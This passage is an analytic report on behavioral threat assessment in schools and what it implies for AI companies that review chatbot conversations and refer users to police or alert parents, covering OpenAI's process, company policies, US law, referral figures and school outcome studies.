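# Lessons from behavioral threat assessment for AI systems that flag imminent harm

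## What is behavioral threat assessment, and how does a team work through a case?

Behavioral threat assessment is a structured process in which a team gathers facts about a person who has caused concern, judges whether that person poses a threat, and manages the risk. Schools, employers, police forces and the agencies that guard public officials all use some version of it. *The State of Behavioral Threat Assessment and Management in K–12 Public Schools* (Diliberti, Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites federal surveys in which the share of American public schools with a threat assessment team rose from 42 percent in 2016 to 85 percent in 2024.

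Companies that run AI chatbots now face a related decision. They scan conversations for signs of violence and sometimes alert the police, a parent or a contact the user has chosen. Threat assessment teams have made such decisions for more than two decades, and researchers have studied some of the results. What these teams do, and why, determines how much of their experience applies to an AI system that has little more than a chat log as evidence.

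### From assassins to schools

The method comes from the US Secret Service, which protects the president and other leaders. Robert Fein, a psychologist who worked with the agency, recalled in KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011) that a few little-publicized cases had alarmed its protective staff, including two in which the authorities intercepted a would-be assassin. The agency's leadership wanted to know more about how such people behave. In 1992 Fein and Secret Service agent Bryan Vossekuil began a five-year study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996.

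One aim was to find common traits, but the 83 people fit no single type. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) reports that they ranged in age from 16 to 73, that almost half had attended college or graduate school, and that few had ever been arrested for a violent crime. The similarities were in what they did beforehand. Most took several of these steps: choosing a target, finding out where the target would be, getting a weapon, looking over the security and making a plan. The idea of an attack usually grew over weeks, months or years.

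That finding undercut profiling, which means compiling a description of the typical attacker from past cases and then looking for people who match it. Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues give two objections to profiling in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*. Attacks are so rare that most people who fit the profile will never attack anyone, and some attackers don't fit the profile, so it misses them. Their example of such an attacker is Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford in 1975. The accepted profile at the time described a slightly built, foreign-born, unemployed man between 20 and 40, a loner with delusions. Moore was a stocky American woman in her mid-forties with a son and a full-time job as an accountant.

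The FBI came to the same view of school shooters. It began studying them in 1998 and eventually reviewed 18 cases. After the Columbine High School shooting of April 1999, it brought 160 educators, clinicians, police officers and prosecutors, including staff from all 18 schools, to a symposium in Leesburg, Virginia. The monograph that followed in 2000, *The School Shooter* by FBI agent Mary Ellen O'Toole, rejects both profiles and checklists. It warns that a published list of warning signs will label many nonviolent students as dangerous, because a great many adolescents show some of the traits on it. O'Toole told a meeting of suicide researchers that the red-flag list people kept asking for "simply doesn't exist," PsychiatryOnline reported.

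Meanwhile, the Secret Service and the Department of Education examined 37 school attacks from 1974 to 2000. The attackers in these federal studies were often bullied, angry and depressed, but so are far too many other students for those traits to identify likely attackers. However, almost all of the attackers had told other students what they meant to do. *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2019) traces the case for threat assessment in schools to this finding, because some of the shootings might not have happened if those students had come forward and someone had looked into what they reported.

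### Making a threat and posing one

Behavioral threat assessment distinguishes making a threat, which means saying that one will do harm, from posing a threat, which means showing intent and preparation to do it. A person can do either without the other, and much of the method follows from this distinction.

In their Secret Service study, Fein and Vossekuil found that none of the 43 people who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Of all 83 people studied, fewer than a tenth had sent one to the target or to the police. Someone set on an attack has an obvious reason to keep quiet in front of the people who could stop it. Plenty of others threaten because they are angry, want attention, or want to frighten somebody, and have no plan to attack. An investigator therefore looks at whether recent behavior suggests movement toward violence. A threat is one reason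 to start looking, and none should be ignored, but an investigator can begin without one.

Sometimes a person both makes a threat and takes steps toward carrying it out. Vossekuil and colleagues describe a nurse in San Diego who lost custody of her daughter, lost a series of lawsuits over it, and wrote to the US Supreme Court in 1996 that only something like the Oklahoma City bombing gets results. She told coworkers that she would shoot the justices if the Court refused her case. From those facts, she might have been only a furious litigant. Then the Court refused, and she took a job near Washington, visited the Court's building at least twice, signed up for shooting lessons and asked a friend to sell her assets. These later facts made her case grave. The FBI arrested her, and a court convicted her of threatening the chief justice.

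Her remarks to coworkers are an example of leakage, which means telling a third party, directly or indirectly, about an intent to attack. Meloy and O'Toole (2011) class it as one of several "warning behaviors." Attackers who never threaten their targets can still be noticed through leakage. About two-thirds of the people in the Secret Service study had said or written something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

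The study looked only at people who attacked or nearly did. It can show that leakage is common among attackers, but without a comparison group it can't show how many people say similar things and never attack. O'Toole makes the more general point that a clue that helps explain an attack in hindsight does not necessarily predict the next one.

After gathering the facts, an assessor can combine them using structured professional judgment, a compromise between counting risk factors and going by instinct. The assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors, so as not to overlook any, and then reaches a reasoned overall judgment without adding up a score. Several workplace instruments take this form. Vossekuil and colleagues object to counting risk factors and acting above a cutoff because the research behind such factors comes mostly from criminal offenders and psychiatric patients, and concerns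 violence in general. They note that a person with few of the usual factors and an evident plan could therefore be rated low risk. When assessors go by instinct, two of them may look at different things, and neither can explain the result.

O'Toole's procedure for schools comes close to it. The assessor first considers how specific and plausible the threat is, then the student's personality, family, school and wider social life, taking everything together. O'Toole says that no "magical" number of traits identifies a dangerous student, but also tells assessors to look for problems on a majority of the items in each area and to worry more as the problems mount up. This involves some counting, so the line between judgment and scoring is less clear in practice than the definitions suggest.

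### The CSTAG decision tree

The Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG) describe the process more explicitly than most. Dewey Cornell, a forensic clinical psychologist at the University of Virginia, developed them with colleagues in 2001. He had contributed a case to the FBI's study, about a 14-year-old boy charged with a mass shooting at his school, and at first doubted that a technique for stopping assassins would suit adolescents. Teenagers often make threats, mostly without meaning them, and schools have to keep educating the students who make them. The guidelines therefore aim to clear harmless cases quickly and leave time for the few serious ones.

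The research on CSTAG calls for caution because Cornell, who has led much of it, discloses a financial interest in CSTAG training. CSTAG also isn't typical of what schools do. Diliberti and colleagues surveyed 1,746 principals in early 2025 and found that most schools develop their own models, and that about half of them lack formal policies or written procedures.

A CSTAG team usually includes a school administrator, several mental health professionals such as a counselor, a psychologist and a social worker, and a school resource officer (a police officer posted to the school) if there is one. A nurse or a special education teacher may also join (Cornell, 2023, *Behavioral Threat Assessment and Intervention in Schools*). Schools use a team to bring in several perspectives and to keep one alarmed or overconfident adult from deciding alone.

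Step 1 is to find out what happened. The team interviews the student, the intended victim and any witnesses, and writes down the exact words of the threat. The current version of the guidelines, which Cornell (2025), in *Why Our Schools Need Behavioral Threat Assessment*, lays out, supplies six standard questions for the student:

- What happened today?
- What exactly did you say and do?
- What did you mean by it?
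- How do you think the other person feels about it?
- Why did you say it?
- What are you going to do now?

If nobody communicated an intent to harm, and no behavior suggests one, the case closes as no threat.

At step 2 the team tries to resolve the matter as a transient threat, which is a statement made in anger, jest or frustration with no lasting intent to harm. A credible explanation, a retraction or an apology is enough. If the attempt fails, the threat is substantive, meaning that the intent to harm persists. At step 3 the team takes protective action and grades the threat as serious or very serious. A threat to hit, fight or beat someone up is serious, and the case can end at this step. A threat to kill, to rape or to cause very serious injury with a weapon is very serious. For these threats, the team conducts a safety evaluation at step 4, then carries out and monitors a plan at step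 5.

| Category | What the team has concluded | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | A false rumor, a misunderstanding, or anger without any intent to harm | No protective action, though the anger may merit attention |
| Transient | A joke, rhetoric or an outburst that the student can explain, retract or apologize for | Settle the conflict; add services such as counseling if useful |
| Serious substantive | A lasting intent to fight | Take precautions, warn the intended victim and the parents, work on the conflict, discipline where appropriate |
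| Very serious substantive | A lasting intent to kill, rape or gravely injure | All of the above, plus mental health screening, a police investigation and a safety plan; perhaps a brief suspension in the meantime |

When the team can't resolve a threat, or is unsure what to make of it, Cornell directs it to treat the threat as substantive. This presumably means that a sullen or frightened student who explains a stupid remark poorly gets the heavier response, at least until the team learns more.

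### One remark, four outcomes

Cornell teaches the tree with an invented case. Two students tell a teacher that a boy named Ben said in the school library that he was going to kill another student, Caleb. As an exercise, Cornell gives several versions of what happens next. The classifications here come from applying the tree.

Suppose first that Ben admits he said it. He says he was angry because Caleb had been trash-talking about a basketball game, and that he only wants to beat Caleb's team next week. He has no interest in killing anyone, and he apologizes. At step 1 the answer is yes, because "kill" on its face communicates an intent to harm. At step 2 the team classifies the threat as transient, because Ben has explained himself and apologized, the witnesses support his account, and nothing contradicts it. The team might sit the two boys down together, and nobody needs to guard Caleb.

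Suppose instead that Ben denies having said anything about Caleb. The school resource officer tells the team that the two boys belong to rival gangs and that Ben is rumored to have a gun. Two witnesses still report a threat to kill, so the answer at step 1 is again yes. Step 2 fails because Ben can't explain or take back a remark he denies making, and the officer's information makes the remark more worrying. The threat is therefore substantive, and it is very serious because it is a threat to kill. The team takes immediate precautions, which could include close supervision and a search for a weapon. It also warns Caleb and his parents and contacts Ben's parents. Ben may spend a few days out of school. Meanwhile, a mental health professional interviews him, the police look for the gun and for signs of planning, and the team talks to the teachers and others who know him. The team uses these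 findings to write a safety plan that sets the conditions for Ben's return. It then keeps in touch with him and revises the plan as needed.

Nobody has established that Ben would have shot anyone. The gun is a rumor and may not exist. When the team classifies the threat as "very serious substantive," it is deciding how to respond while it gathers the facts.

The case has two further versions. In one, the witnesses misheard a conversation about the video game Fortnite, and there was no threat. In the other, Ben says that he won't kill anyone but expects a fight if the trash talk goes on, which makes the threat serious substantive. So the same overheard remark can fall into any of the four categories. The team classifies it using information from outside the remark: Ben's answers, the accounts of Caleb and the witnesses, and what the officer knows.

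### Zero tolerance and automatic removal

Under a zero-tolerance policy, a school removes any student who makes a threat, regardless of context or seriousness. Ben would be sent home for the basketball remark as well as for the gang dispute, and he might be sent home over Fortnite if the principal acted on the first report. O'Toole argues that a school that treats all threats alike overreacts to trivial ones and may underestimate serious ones.

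Sending a dangerous student away can raise the risk in some cases, according to Diliberti and colleagues, by cutting the student off from support and oversight, even though it looks like the safe choice. In the gang version of the case, suspension alone would leave Ben at home with his grievance, and the question of the gun would remain unanswered.

Threat assessment can still lead to a student's removal from school. Cornell describes a 15-year-old in Virginia who wrote a "hit list." Parents and teachers pressed the principal to expel him. The team found that he was a new student with speech and learning problems, and that he was feebly trying to intimidate classmates who had teased and rejected him. He had no serious plan. He received counseling and special education services and spent time at an alternative school before he returned. This is a success story from the method's leading advocate,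 so it illustrates the approach but is weak evidence that it works. Comparisons with zero-tolerance schools have found more counseling and fewer long-term suspensions under threat assessment, although CNA (2026), a research organization, calls the evidence mixed.

### False alarms and misses

A team can make a false positive error, treating someone as dangerous who would not have done harm, or a false negative error, failing to treat someone as dangerous who goes on to do harm. Cornell calls the matching mistakes in a school's response overreaction and underreaction.

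Teams eventually learn about their false negatives, but mostly not about their false positives. If a team intervenes and no attack follows, either the team prevented one or there was never going to be one, and the two look identical from the outside. This makes any count of successes hard to interpret, for schools and for anyone else who intervenes early.

Cornell's partial answer is that prevention does not require prediction. Seat belts and speed limits, for example, save lives even though nobody can say which drivers will crash. Similarly, a team can offer a bullied student counseling without knowing whether that student would ever have hurt someone, because the counseling is worth having either way. The argument is much weaker when the response is force, because harsher responses do more harm when the team's judgment is wrong. Unneeded counseling takes an hour of a student's week, which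 is much less than a student loses through a wrongful arrest.

Two more terms describe how often screening will be right. The base rate is how common the feared event is in the whole group being screened. It is tiny for school shootings, since Cornell counts 22 American schools, out of about 130,000, that had a shooting homicide in 2024. The positive predictive value is the share of people flagged by the screening who would have done harm.

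Positive predictive value differs from the share of attackers who showed a given sign, though people often confuse the two. The Secret Service's two-thirds figure is the share of attackers, found by looking back at what they had said. A team, or a company reading chat logs, has to judge from what someone said whether that person will attack. A sign can appear in nearly every attacker's history and still have a very low positive predictive value if enough harmless people show it too. O'Toole called this "simple statistical logic" and gave it as the reason the FBI told schools to stop trying to predict the next shooter and to assess the threats in front of them.

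## How do AI companies decide today whether to tell someone about a conversation?

A school's threat assessment team usually starts work when somebody reports a student, whereas an AI company starts with software that scans users' conversations and flags a few for closer review. A flag is not a finding that the person is dangerous. Staff review the flagged conversations and can dismiss the flag or close the account. They can also tell someone outside the company, either by sending an alert to a person such as a parent or by making a referral, which is a report to the police or another state authority on the company's own initiative.

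OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published the fullest account of how it decides whether to tell someone about a conversation. Its competitors disclose much less, mostly in privacy policies and terms of service.

### From flag to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes these steps. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, using tools including classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as threatening and harmless), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.

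Trained staff then assess each flagged conversation or account. They can see the exchange, the conversation around it and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time." OpenAI limits their access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. It says it uses people at this stage because software may detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant, which is a sensible reason.

The reviewers judge both whether the user broke OpenAI's rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. The answers can differ. For example, someone who asks for help writing a menacing letter to a neighbor has broken the rules but may not intend to hurt anyone.

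Suppose a user types "they're all going to pay on Monday." If the rest of the conversation is about a screenplay, the reviewer can dismiss the flag. If the user wants help frightening a former employer, OpenAI can impose a ban, which may mean disabling the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to block new ones. The user can appeal the ban. If the user has also mentioned buying a gun and visiting the office, the case would presumably get a deeper investigation.

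OpenAI reserves that stage for a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators rate the overall risk using "structured criteria," and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. This may resemble structured professional judgment, but OpenAI has not published the criteria or said whether investigators add up a score. When conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," the company notifies the police. OpenAI tells only the user about most bans, including those for violence.

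In October 2026 OpenAI announced two milder measures, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats.

OpenAI does not say that its reviewers ask users what they meant or talk to anyone who knows them. Those interviews are the first step in the CSTAG process, and they determined the outcome in every version of the case about Ben and Caleb. An OpenAI reviewer has a written record that may be longer and franker than any a school would get, but has to interpret it without the user's help.

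The record also covers only what OpenAI can link to one person, so banning a user, like expelling a student, can mean losing track of them. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described a failure of this kind in a February letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, the company had banned an account whose owner went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the killer's second ChatGPT account only after the killer's name became public.

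### How OpenAI's referral rule changed

In August 2025, OpenAI publicly described its rule for reporting conversations to the police in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post mostly about users in emotional distress. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer" the case to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. Noor Al-Sibai of the news site Futurism wrote that people were incensed, and that OpenAI had buried the disclosure in the middle of a long post.

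OpenAI made its decision on the Tumbler Ridge account two months before that post. O'Leary's letter shows that the account went through automated detection and human review, and that the reviewers considered a referral. They banned the user but did not tell the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning." The detection software had worked, and the outcome depended on where OpenAI had set the threshold for a referral.

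By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria to allow for a user who never discusses the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it found it today. She also wrote that work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months ago," which was before the shooting. She did not mention reviewing accounts that OpenAI had closed under the stricter criteria, which would have been an obvious step, though perhaps an expensive one.

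In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

The April 2026 post made the looser criteria public. Its wording is also firmer than in August 2025: OpenAI now writes that it "notifies" the police, where it used to write that it "may refer" a case. OpenAI still requires an imminent risk, but it has not explained how a reviewer should judge that an attack is near when no date is stated. It writes only that there "may still be potential risk of imminent and credible violence," which hedges three times and gives a user little idea of when OpenAI would notify the police.

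OpenAI still seems to exclude self-harm from police referrals. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed six companies' policies in October 2026, treats the exclusion as still in effect because OpenAI's April post did not change it.

### Parents and trusted contacts

For self-harm, OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents if they have linked their ChatGPT account to the teenager's, an option available since the fall of 2025. It may send the alert by email, text message or push notification when software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alert includes only the information parents need to keep the teenager safe, and they can't read the teenager's conversations.

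These notices originally did not cover violence against others. In July, OpenAI extended them to violent threats and acts of violence, but parents are notified only after the company has deactivated the linked teenager's account (*Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026). At the end of October, Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI was working on earlier alerts, for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

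It isn't clear how reliably the notices go out. In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, published tests in which its researchers posed as children. ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all the cases where a child appeared to be in crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The group has a stake in the result because its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, and the reported examples concern self-harm, eating disorders and poisons, not attacks on others. But OpenAI's own posts about the notices give no figures for how often they work.

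Adults have a separate, optional feature called Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the start of its rollout on May 7. A user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The user can remove the contact at any time.

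The announcement was still on OpenAI's site in October 2026, when Cheon and colleagues collected it as the company's current description of the feature. The feature covers only self-harm. If an adult talks about killing a former partner, the published alerts don't apply, and OpenAI's remaining options are to act against the account or call the police. OpenAI also doesn't list the intended victim among the people it may contact.

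In July 2026, Meta introduced alerts for the parents of teenagers who use Meta AI. Cheon and colleagues report that a dedicated AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager refers to self-harm, even subtly, and that Meta says staff will review every flagged chat before an alert goes out. When the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta will "err on the side of caution and alert the parent." This policy accepts more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives. That tradeoff is easier to defend when the result is a message to a parent rather than a visit from the police, although some teenagers have good reason to fear how a parent will respond.

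### What US law allows

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, restricts what email and messaging providers can do with their customers' private communications. The police generally need a warrant to get the contents, and a provider may volunteer them only under listed exceptions. One exception lets a provider disclose communications to the government if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception covers only communications that relate to the emergency.

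The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so a provider that sees a credible threat and does not report it has not broken this Act. By contrast, federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. Cheon and colleagues argue that differences in how the companies handle threats of violence therefore reflect the companies' own choices.

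It is uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. Cheon and colleagues use the emergency exception as a point of comparison and deliberately leave that question open. They cite Christakis, who describes the exception as part of a framework built for email. An email provider carries messages between people, whereas a chatbot user writes to the company's own system.

If the Act applies, a company needs one of its exceptions to voluntarily disclose a conversation to the government. The emergency exception would not cover a threat to property alone, though a separate exception lets providers protect their own rights and property. If the Act doesn't apply, the user's protection depends much more on the company's published policies.

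### What six companies disclose

To find out what those policies contain, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Meta AI), Microsoft (Copilot) and xAI (Grok). They compared the documents with their own criteria for when a referral is justified, such as severe harm and human review. Three of the researchers independently judged each company on eight items, making 48 judgments each. All three agreed on 41 (85 percent), and they used the majority judgment for the other seven.

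That is decent agreement, but it's weaker where the policies are vague. The three agreed on whether each of the six companies requires imminent harm, but they agreed on the severity of harm for only four companies and on limits to the information handed over for only three. They worked from shared guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are right.

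| Company | Stated grounds for telling others | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others; the privacy policy also allows sharing to protect rights and property | Trained staff review the case |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property; the terms also allow reports at the company's "sole discretion" | Not stated |
| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated |
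| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies, fraud and protecting Meta's property | "Our assessment," without naming who makes it |
| Microsoft | Emergencies with danger of death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its employees or its customers | Not stated |
| xAI | Protecting rights, property or the personal safety of any person | Not stated |

OpenAI is the most specific of the six companies. It is the only one that limits referrals to imminent danger to other people, states that humans review cases before a referral, and rules out sending self-harm cases to the police. The other five companies' documents do not rule out passing a conversation about suicide to the police. Only Microsoft states that it hands over "limited information," but the statement is on a company-wide page that may not apply to Copilot. Google and xAI reserve the right to disclose information to others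 but do not name the police as a recipient.

None of the six companies requires that the target of a threat be identifiable, or explains which facts lead to a referral. None promises to tell users that it has referred them, although five have a policy of telling users when a government asks for their data.

OpenAI's lead depends on how one reads its documents. Its privacy policy, updated in September 2026, still allows it to share personal data with governments to protect its rights and property, or when it decides at its sole discretion that a user has broken its terms. The researchers first took such broad clauses as the real scope of what a company might do, and under that reading no company limits its referrals to imminent danger. After the first round, they decided that specific passages about referrals outrank general ones and re-judged the seven affected answers.

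Both documents may well be accurate, because the safety post describes what OpenAI's staff do now, while the privacy policy describes what the company reserves the right to do. Users would therefore be unwise to treat the safety post as a promise.

The documents can also understate what a company does. Anthropic's policies don't mention human review before a referral, but a case from September 2026 included it. Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, reported that Anthropic had told the police about a Claude conversation in which a woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a Florida sheriff's office. According to Cheon and colleagues, automated monitoring flagged her messages and staff reviewed them before anyone contacted the authorities.

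Anthropic has published more about how it detects violations than about how it decides on referrals. In a European transparency document, it says its classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations in real time while the main conversation continues. Its September 2026 privacy policy allows it to share information if it believes in good faith that one of four grounds applies. The forum post *Anthropic's new privacy policy* lists these as complying with the law, preventing serious harm, dealing with fraud or other illegal activity, and enforcing its terms or protecting rights and safety. The last two are broad enough to cover many conversations in which nobody is in danger. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counted two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and noted that the company had published no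 threshold for either.

The other companies' latest policies are no more precise. Google's took effect on October 1, 2026, and Meta's in July. xAI updated its policy on October 11 but did not change the relevant clauses. Grok on the social network X falls under X's own policies, which Cheon and colleagues did not review.

### The published numbers

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. According to O'Leary's letter, ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. That rate fits OpenAI's description of referral as a rare last step, but it doesn't show whether the company referred the right people.

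Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, found almost no detail in the announcement beyond the number. OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies involved, say how many referrals concerned threats against specific people, or give a count of arrests or charges. It also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser criteria increased referrals. OpenAI claimed that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots," and linked to news reports about two cases as support, though the accused man in one of them denies guilt.

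The count also omits the earlier stages. To judge the process, an outsider would want to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those the reviewers dismissed, and how many ended in a ban. Reviewers who dismiss 99 of every 100 flags are removing most of the software's mistakes, but if they dismiss very few, either the software is very accurate or the review is a formality.

OpenAI regularly publishes figures on its dealings with governments. Its *Trust & transparency* page for January to June 2026 lists 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. It also lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives the mandatory reports of child sexual abuse material. The page does not include a separate figure for referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

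OpenAI received fewer than five emergency requests a month in the first half of the year, and made more than 66 referrals a month in the third quarter. The periods differ, and requests and referrals may not be counted in the same units, but the gap is wide. OpenAI now seems to contact the police about emergencies far more often than they contact it.

Anthropic's figures have the same gap. The company reported no emergency requests for July to December 2025, but that category covers requests from law enforcement, so it would not include a referral like the Florida one.

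OpenAI has promised to publish more in a new Community Safety Report, which will come out every six months. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The report is supposed to explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence, and to include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data." Rijo notes that OpenAI has not specified which data it will include. The company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. It also has not promised to follow up on the people it refers and count how many turned out to pose no threat.

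## Does threat assessment in schools reduce violence and improve what happens to students?

Researchers have followed up tens of thousands of American students after a threat assessment. OpenAI has not promised similar follow-up for the people it refers to the police, so the school studies are the obvious place to look for evidence on outcomes. There is fairly good evidence that schools trained in Cornell's CSTAG method give fewer long suspensions to students who make threats and arrange more counseling for them. The evidence on violence is poor because the one randomized trial was far too small to detect a difference, and the big statewide studies had no comparison schools without threat assessment.

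### The 2012 trial

Dewey Cornell, Korrie Allen and Xitao Fan ran the trial in a Virginia school system with 40 schools and about 32,000 students. Their paper appears in *Threat Assessment Research Publications*, a collection from Cornell's research group, the Virginia Youth Violence Project. CSTAG was then called the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines.

The researchers chose 20 schools by coin toss, selecting separately among the elementary, middle and high schools. Staff from those schools attended a one-day workshop at the start of the year, and the other 20 schools waited a year for the training. Before the workshop, both groups had typically responded to a threat by suspending the student, and had referred fewer than one student in five for support.

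During the year, the schools learned of threats by 201 students, 100 in the trained schools and 101 in the others. Principals filled in a form on each case.

| What the school did after the threat | Trained schools | Other schools | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided counseling | 56% | 25% | 3.98 |
| Met with the student's parents | 75% | 55% | 2.57 |
| Imposed a long-term suspension (over 10 days) | 25% | 49% | 0.35 |
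| Moved the student to an alternative school | 4% | 20% | 0.13 |
| Notified the victim's parents | 79% | 81% | 1.57 (not statistically significant) |

The odds ratios are adjusted for the student's sex and race, the type of school and the severity of the threat. The paper describes students in the trained schools as "close to four times as likely" to receive counseling, but the rates were 56 percent and 25 percent, a little more than a twofold difference. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when an outcome is common. Long suspensions were about half as common in the trained schools, not a third as common as the odds ratio might suggest. Both effects are still large for one day of training.

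The trial provides less evidence about whether the students were better off. The workshop taught staff to involve parents, arrange counseling and avoid long suspensions, and the researchers measured whether staff did those things, but not whether the students behaved better, learned more or felt better afterward. A student who keeps coming to school instead of missing more than two weeks presumably benefits, though this is an inference.

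The trial produced no result on violence. Only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, and the researchers judged that too few to compare the two groups.

### Schools that chose the guidelines

*Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) compared 971 Virginia schools that used the guidelines with 824 that didn't. The schools using them had 19 percent fewer long-term suspensions and 8 percent fewer short-term suspensions. In an earlier study of high schools, long-term suspensions fell from 8.2 to 3.9 per 1,000 students at the 23 schools that adopted the guidelines and stayed at 10.9 at the 26 that did not.

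These schools chose for themselves whether to use threat assessment. A principal who volunteers for a less punitive method may already be moving away from suspensions, so a drop in suspensions could be wrongly credited to the method.

In *BTAM*, a review for CNA, Daviess (2026) still cites a 79 percent drop in bullying infractions, which also comes from the high school study. Infractions per 1,000 students fell from 5.3 to 1.1 in the schools that adopted the guidelines and rose from 1.2 to 2.0 in the comparison schools. An unusually high rate tends to fall the next year even without intervention, so threat assessment may account for little of this drop.

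The same caution applies to a field test in Memphis, where disciplinary referrals fell by about 55 percent among students whom principals had sent to a central threat assessment team. The principals chose students who were doing particularly badly at the time, and the test had no comparison group, so referrals might have fallen without the team.

A comparison of middle schools is somewhat more encouraging because it uses a statewide survey of students and teachers, not only administrators' records. According to the University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research*, students at 166 schools using the guidelines reported less aggression and fairer discipline than students at 119 schools without threat assessment. Teachers there also reported feeling safer. The comparison adjusted for school size, racial composition and poverty, but could not rule out that calmer schools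 were quicker to adopt the guidelines.

A 2025 survey of 121 California high schools, part of a doctoral dissertation, had a less favorable result. Daviess reports no reduction in suspension rates at schools that used threat assessment more.

The California result may not contradict the Virginia ones, because a school can have a threat assessment team without following CSTAG. Maeng and Cornell compared students assessed in CSTAG schools with those assessed in schools using a more general approach. The odds of suspension were 41 percent lower in the CSTAG schools. None of the students in the CSTAG schools were expelled, compared with 1.7 percent in the other schools. If that difference is real, a school can set up a threat assessment team and still suspend students about as often as before.

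### Virginia's statewide program

Virginia required all its public schools to have threat assessment teams by July 2014, but did not require them to use CSTAG. *Student Threat Assessment as a Safe and Supportive Prevention Strategy* (Cornell and Maeng, 2020) studied the results using a safety survey that about 1,900 schools complete each year.

The schools reported more than 12,000 cases in 2017–18. In about 97 percent of them, the student did not try to carry out the threat. In the rest, staff averted the attempt, except in fewer than 1 percent of all cases, where there was a fight or assault without serious injury. About 84 percent of the students stayed at their school. Cornell and Maeng call the program "highly successful."

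That judgment is too generous for the data. Virginia law also assigns suicide threats to these teams, and 60 percent of the cases involved only a threat of self-harm. The 97 percent figure therefore seems to combine two quite different problems, and it doesn't measure how often a threat against another person leads to violence. In 2016, the state also started collecting less data on individual cases to reduce paperwork, so the researchers could not track whether teams' decisions improved over time.

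The project was supposed to include a randomized trial of online training in threat assessment. According to *Student Threat Assessment*, a summary of the project, the researchers could not recruit enough schools, so they compared participants before and after the training instead. Students, parents and staff knew more about threat assessment afterward, and students said they were more willing to report a threat. These gains are useful, especially because many school attackers had told other students about their plans, but the researchers did not measure whether students went on to report more threats.

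### Florida in 2021–22

Florida's data give a better picture of threats against other people because they exclude self-harm cases. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in 2018, the state gave every public school 17 months to adopt CSTAG. *Statewide Implementation of School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, 2024) covers 23,135 cases from the 2021–22 school year, from 60 of the state's 67 districts and six specialty schools, which together enroll about 90 percent of Florida's public school students. About 0.91 percent of students in those districts had a threat assessment that year, or roughly five to eight cases at a typical school.

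Teams found no threat in 17.8 percent of cases, a transient threat in 64 percent, a serious substantive threat in 13.4 percent, and a very serious substantive threat in 4.7 percent. So more than four in five cases needed no protective action, which fits Cornell's original aim of clearing harmless cases quickly.

| School response | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| At least one support service | 73% |
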